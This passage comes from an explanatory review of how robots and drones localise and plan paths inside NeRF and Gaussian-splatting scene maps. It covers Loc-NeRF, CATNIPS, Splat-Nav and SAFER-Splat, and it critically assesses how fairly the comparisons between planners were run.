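This removes much of the dependence on the first guess, because one particle near the true pose can be enough. In a test on 20 real photographs, Maggio and colleagues spread the particles through a cube two metres wide and let them face any compass direction. The cube's centre was up to a metre from the true position along each axis. On average the particles converged to an accurate pose, while iNeRF produced no valid result. The camera's tilt was known from the start, as it would be on a robot with motion sensors.

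With help from the Stanford team, Maggio and colleagues also compared their system, Loc-NeRF, with the 2022 filter on 18 simulated Stonehenge flights. Both methods used the same NeRF and motion model, and rendered the same number of pixels per camera image. Loc-NeRF had lower average errors in position and rotation and could recover from bad estimates, but the process loss made the 2022 filter more robust where the NeRF rendered poorly.

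For the test on a real robot, a person carried a camera through the area to collect the training pictures. Maggio and colleagues then recorded camera and motion-sensor data from a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and processed the recording on a laptop at its original speed. The system started with 400 particles and updated 0.9 times per second. After about six updates, it could drop to 150 particles and update 2.5 times per second. Between updates, a separate program used the camera and motion sensors to track the motion 15 times per second.

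So position tracking in a NeRF could keep up with a real robot within a year of the Stanford preprint, but this test did not include planning or control. Maggio and colleagues also could not measure the tracking's accuracy, because they had no independent record of the robot's position. Instead, they rendered the view from the estimated pose at four moments and showed that it looked like the camera image.

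Computing time remained a problem. *NeRF-VINS* (2023) says iNeRF, Loc-NeRF and the Stanford system are limited by slow rendering and computationally heavy image alignment. *Fast Global Localization on Neural Radiance Field* (2024) speeds up Loc-NeRF by rejecting poor particles and working from coarse to fine. In *Splat-Nav*, Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024) dropped photometric matching, which they say generally works only when the initial guess is close to the true pose. Their system produced about 25 pose estimates per second, and they also flew it on real drones.

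## How was the paper received, and what did later work change?

Surveys treat the paper as an early method for planning in a NeRF, and later papers usually call it NeRF-Nav. *Neural Fields in Robotics* (Irshad, Comi and colleagues, 2024) opens its account of planning with the same basic design, in which a planner and a state estimator use the NeRF's density in a loop. *Neural Radiance Fields for the Real World* (2025) names NeRF-Nav first among path-planning methods but wrongly credits it with "real-time dynamic replanning", since the 2022 system ran far slower than real time.

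The same Stanford lab followed the paper up directly, replacing first the collision penalty and then the NeRF itself.

### CATNIPS turns the penalty into a probability

The 2022 planner did not let users set a limit on risk. Chen and two colleagues, who had all worked on the 2022 paper, made this possible in *CATNIPS*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2024.

They treat the NeRF as a Poisson point process, a standard model for particles scattered at random through space. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of particles per unit of volume, the chance that a region $B$ contains none is

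$$P(\text{no particles in } B) = e^{-\Lambda(B)}, \qquad \Lambda(B) = \int_B \lambda(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}$$

If $B$ is the space that the robot's body fills, $\Lambda(B)$ is the expected number of particles in that space. When $\Lambda(B)$ is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the body touches nothing, and when it is 2, the chance is about 14%. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the sum in the 2022 formula. The integral also covers the body's volume instead of the distance it travels, so a drone that hovers inside a wall now fails the check.

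A NeRF's density is measured per metre along a ray, while $\lambda$ is measured per cubic metre, so converting between them requires the size of the particles. If each particle blocks one square centimetre and there are 20,000 per cubic metre, a ray meets 2 per metre on average, the same density as the haze in the earlier example. But 2 million particles of one square millimetre each would give the same density and the same photographs. Because the photographs don't determine the particle size, Chen and colleagues choose one that matches the smallest detail the NeRF could have learned, roughly one pixel wide.

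They also allow the robot's body to overlap a small volume of particles. The test becomes whether the number of particles inside the body, $X$, is likely to stay at or below a limit $N$:

$$P(X \le N) = e^{-\Lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\frac{\Lambda^i}{i!}$$

With a permitted overlap of $10^{-6}$ (in the scene's units) and the paper's particle volume of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, the limit is 50 particles. A position where the expected number of particles is 40 would pass at almost exactly the 95% level.

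That particle volume seems to be a mistake. The area and length that Chen and colleagues list for a particle multiply to $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which would raise the limit to 5,000 particles. The 95% line would then fall at an expected number of about 4,885, or 98% of the limit instead of 80%. This modest shift fits their statement that the result is fairly insensitive to particle size. But with such small particles, the random variation almost averages out, so the test is close to a plain cutoff on the total density inside the robot.

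The averaging depends on the Poisson model's assumption that particles in different places are independent, but errors in a real NeRF often aren't. If the NeRF has placed a wall 5 cm too far back, it is wrong about the whole wall at once. The problem with glass also remains, since the probability comes from the same density.

### How CATNIPS plans, and what it guarantees

Before planning, the software divides the scene into a grid, typically 150 voxels along each side. For each voxel, it adds up the density everywhere the robot could touch if its centre were there, and marks the voxel unsafe if the position fails the probability test. The resulting map is specific to that robot. To keep this fast, Chen and colleagues enclose the robot in a sphere, so their planner can't turn a couch-shaped robot to fit through a narrow gap, as the 2022 planner could.

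The planner finds a rough route through the safe voxels with A*, surrounds it with boxes, and expands each box until it meets an unsafe voxel. It then fits smooth Bézier curves inside the boxes. A Bézier curve has a few control points and stays within the smallest convex shape that contains them, so if the control points are inside a box, the whole curve is too. This includes the parts between waypoints, where the 2022 planner could miss a thin wall.

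Chen and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for each point of the path, not for the path as a whole. If a path had 20 stretches, each with an independent 5% risk, every stretch would meet the 95% requirement, but the robot would get through all of them only 36% of the time. In their experiments, the share of whole paths that stayed within the permitted overlap was usually close to the chosen level too, though the theory does not guarantee this.

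### NeRF-Nav in a harder test

Chen and colleagues compared CATNIPS with NeRF-Nav on 100 pairs of start and goal positions in each of three scenes. One was the simulated Stonehenge, and the other two, Statues and Flightroom, were real places they had photographed with a phone.

They tested NeRF-Nav with collision penalty weights of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and some of its paths ran into the mesh at every weight. Larger weights made the paths safer on average, but a weight of 10,000 typically caused numerical problems in the optimiser. NeRF-Nav's paths also strayed furthest from the shortest route, so it wasn't trading safety for efficiency.

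This evidence is unfavourable to the planner and much stronger than the 10 or 20 flights in the original comparison. The Stonehenge result is the most reliable because Stonehenge is the simulated scene, the only one with an exact mesh. Chen and colleagues plot the distances but don't state what share of the paths collided. They also ran NeRF-Nav for 1,000 optimisation steps, while the original system took 2,500 for a first plan. They say they chose 1,000 to get the safest results from it, but they don't show what happens with more.

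The CATNIPS paper also tested a third planner, which used the same boxes and curves as CATNIPS but marked voxels as unsafe with a simple density cutoff. With a well-chosen cutoff, it was about as safe as CATNIPS. Much of the improvement over NeRF-Nav therefore probably came from confining the path to space already checked, and less from the Poisson model. The model did make tuning easier, since the same CATNIPS settings worked in all three scenes, while a density cutoff of 10,000 worked reasonably in Stonehenge but failed in the two real ones.

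"Safe" is slightly generous here, because the loosest setting let up to 13% of the robot's body overlap the Stonehenge scene, while the strictest allowed 0.3%. The grid and the enclosing sphere add some margin, so actual overlaps were usually smaller than the limit.

CATNIPS takes roughly a second to build its map of unsafe positions, then replans in about 0.3 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 2 seconds for NeRF-Nav. Chen and colleagues also flew a real drone through the Flightroom on ten precomputed paths and two more flights with replanning, all without a collision. They left combining the planner with a NeRF-based position estimator to future work, so these flights did not test the complete loop from the 2022 paper.

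### A safety filter from another group

*Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022), from Tsinghua University and MIT, describes software that checks commands instead of planning a route. It checks each command that another controller is about to give and intervenes if the command looks unsafe.

The check uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the boundary of the unsafe region. The filter limits how quickly this quantity may shrink. For example, a rule might let the robot lose at most 20% of its clearance in one step. At 1 m from a wall it could move 20 cm closer, but at 10 cm only 2 cm. Applying such a rule requires the software to predict what the camera would see after the command, and a NeRF can render that view. Chen and colleagues explain in *CATNIPS* that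 the filter uses the depth in these predicted views, meaning the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

A filter that looks only one step ahead can stop a robot from hitting a wall but can't find the way out of a dead end. A planner such as NeRF-Nav considers the whole route but may allow small collisions. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the two as complementary, since the planner could choose the route and the filter could check each command along it.

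### Splat-Nav replaces the NeRF

Gaussian splatting, which graphics researchers introduced in 2023, describes a scene with many coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. Each has a position, size, shape, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. As with a NeRF, training adjusts these values until the rendered images match the photographs.

To render a picture, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the image and blends them from front to back. If the first one at a pixel has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour and the second half of the remaining 40%. This works like transmittance in a NeRF, but rendering is much faster because there is no neural network to evaluate at hundreds of points along every ray.

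For a planner, the ellipsoids have another advantage, because they are shapes with edges. In *Splat-Nav*, which *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published in 2025, Chen and colleagues check for collisions by testing whether the robot, also an ellipsoid, overlaps any ellipsoid in the map. For two ellipsoids with centres $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and shape matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, they compute

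$$K(s) = (\mu_b-\mu_a)^{\top}\left[\frac{\Sigma_a}{1-s}+\frac{\Sigma_b}{s}\right]^{-1}(\mu_b-\mu_a)$$

The two are apart if $K(s)$ exceeds 1 for some $s$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise they touch or overlap. For two spheres, the largest value of $K$ is the squared distance between the centres divided by the square of the summed radii. If a drone with a radius of 0.25 m and a ball with a radius of 0.15 m have their centres 0.5 m apart, this value is 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6, so they are apart. If the centres are 0.38 m apart, the value is about 0.9 and they overlap.

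The software searches for the best $s$ by halving the range ten times. If it stops slightly short of the best value, it can only underestimate $K$, so it may report a collision that isn't there but never misses a collision with the map. Like CATNIPS, the rest of the planner finds a rough route, builds a corridor of free space around it and fits Bézier curves inside. It replans more than twice per second.

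An ellipsoid in a splat fades out gradually, so planners must choose a cutoff for its edge. Chen and colleagues set it at one standard deviation because renderings of ellipsoids that size match the map's own depth images well. Another planner, GS-Planner, uses three standard deviations, according to *FOCI* (2025). A larger ellipsoid gives more safety margin but closes off more free space. Splatting thus brings back a kind of cutoff that Adamkiewicz and colleagues had tried to avoid, and Chen and colleagues leave its calibration to future work.

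### Finding the drone's position, and 120 flights

Splat-Nav's position estimator renders a colour image and a depth image from a guessed pose. It matches distinctive points between the rendered colour image and the camera image, uses the depth image to locate those points in 3D, and solves for the pose that aligns them. The two images must overlap enough to find matches, so the estimator still depends on a reasonable first guess. For a drone with no initial estimate, Chen and colleagues add a separate start-up procedure, which succeeded in 80% of trials in each of two scenes.

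In the main hardware experiment, a drone flew through a cluttered room to one of four objects, such as a microwave, which the user named in words. There were three control schemes and ten flights for each pairing of scheme and object, or 120 in all. (The preprint gives the total as 126 in its abstract and 124 in its introduction.) The only flight that ended in a collision was one of the 40 that used the new estimator for replanning. The drone flew past its goal, a keyboard, probably because its camera faced an edge of the room that the training video had barely covered.

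For the other three objects, the estimator's average error was about 4 cm and 3 degrees, similar to that of the drone's built-in tracking. That tracking, which combines a camera with motion sensors, supplied the first guess for each image and kept the drone stable, so these flights used more than vision alone. Planning and position estimation also ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, connected to the drone over Wi-Fi. Still, the loop worked on a real drone, whereas the 2022 paper could run it only in simulation.

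### Who did the retesting?

*Splat-Nav* also includes a new comparison with NeRF-Nav, on 100 routes in each of four scenes, and finds Splat-Nav's planner safer. But it measures safety as distance from the splat's ellipsoids, which Splat-Nav's planner is built to avoid, whereas NeRF-Nav planned in a NeRF of the same scene. Where the two models placed a surface differently, NeRF-Nav could score worse because it avoided the NeRF's surface rather than the splat's.

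Chen and colleagues give as their reason that the real scenes have no exact mesh. Stonehenge does, and they used its mesh elsewhere in the paper to compare the shapes of the two models, so a neutral test was possible for that scene. The CATNIPS comparison is therefore better evidence.

Chen and Schwager co-wrote NeRF-Nav and both of the papers that compare newer planners with it. They know how to run the old planner properly, which is an advantage with research code, but they were also promoting a new planner in each later paper. Other groups have developed their own planners for splats. *SplatCtrl* (2026), for example, cites a risk-aware planner by Michaux, Isaacson, Vasudevan and colleagues that appeared in the same journal as CATNIPS and Splat-Nav.

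### Building the map during the flight

NeRF-Nav, CATNIPS and Splat-Nav all need a finished map before the robot moves. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with SAFER-Splat, which trains its map while the drone is flying. Like the filter by Tong and colleagues, SAFER-Splat corrects a pilot's commands only when they would be unsafe.

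The filter ran 15 times per second with 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids in the map. In three real environments, a pilot repeatedly tried to fly the drone into obstacles and could not. On two flights, the drone briefly came 1 to 4 mm closer than the filter allowed because it didn't follow the corrected commands perfectly. The system needed 5 to 30 seconds of flight to build an initial map before the filter could take over. The drone also carried a depth sensor, so this progress came partly from using more than an ordinary camera.

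In simulation, Chen and colleagues also tested the filter by Tong and colleagues. It was more than ten times slower, had serious collisions and failed completely in the Stonehenge scene. The same caution applies as before, because Chen and colleagues again measured safety against a splat. They also trained the filter's NeRF with different software from the original.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Like NeRF-Nav, *FOCI* (2026) accounts for the robot's orientation when planning, which CATNIPS had given up for speed. Its collision formula works with splats and with different kinds of robot. Its tests included a real four-legged robot, a simulated arm and two simulated drones.

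*Splatblox* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) deals with outdoor terrain where something can block light without blocking a robot, such as tall grass. The system labels the terrain with an image-recognition model and rates how hard each ellipsoid is to cross, so it treats grass and tree trunks differently. It then converts these ratings into a distance map, which it combines with laser measurements. In trials with a four-legged robot, its success rate was more than 50% higher than the best rival's. Chopra and colleagues call NeRFs impractical for path planning because they are slow and need a lot of memory.

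Some researchers still use NeRFs for navigation. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) uses one as the overall map for a planetary rover. When the rover detects difficult ground, the software updates its estimates of terrain difficulty across the map and chooses a new route. Over three runs, this method had no collisions, while a version that kept to the original route averaged 4.3. The comparison shows that rerouting helped, but it doesn't test whether a NeRF is a better map than other kinds.

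*Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (Li, Romero and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 paper as its example of using density as a collision penalty, but its own method uses no map of surfaces or densities. The robot stores depth images from earlier visits, each with the pose of the camera that took it. A neural network trained to imitate shortest paths uses these images to choose the next few moves. The robot reached the goal 93.3% of the time in simulated copies of real buildings that were not used in training.

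Li and colleagues also compared the neural network with a conventional planner that used an occupancy grid. The conventional planner did slightly better when all the poses were exact. When they added pose errors of up to 10 cm and 11 degrees, its success rate fell by 42 percentage points, compared with 8 for the neural network. The grid's main problem was that images with wrong poses put obstacles in open corridors. A NeRF trained on photographs with wrong poses could have similar trouble, but Li and colleagues did not test one.
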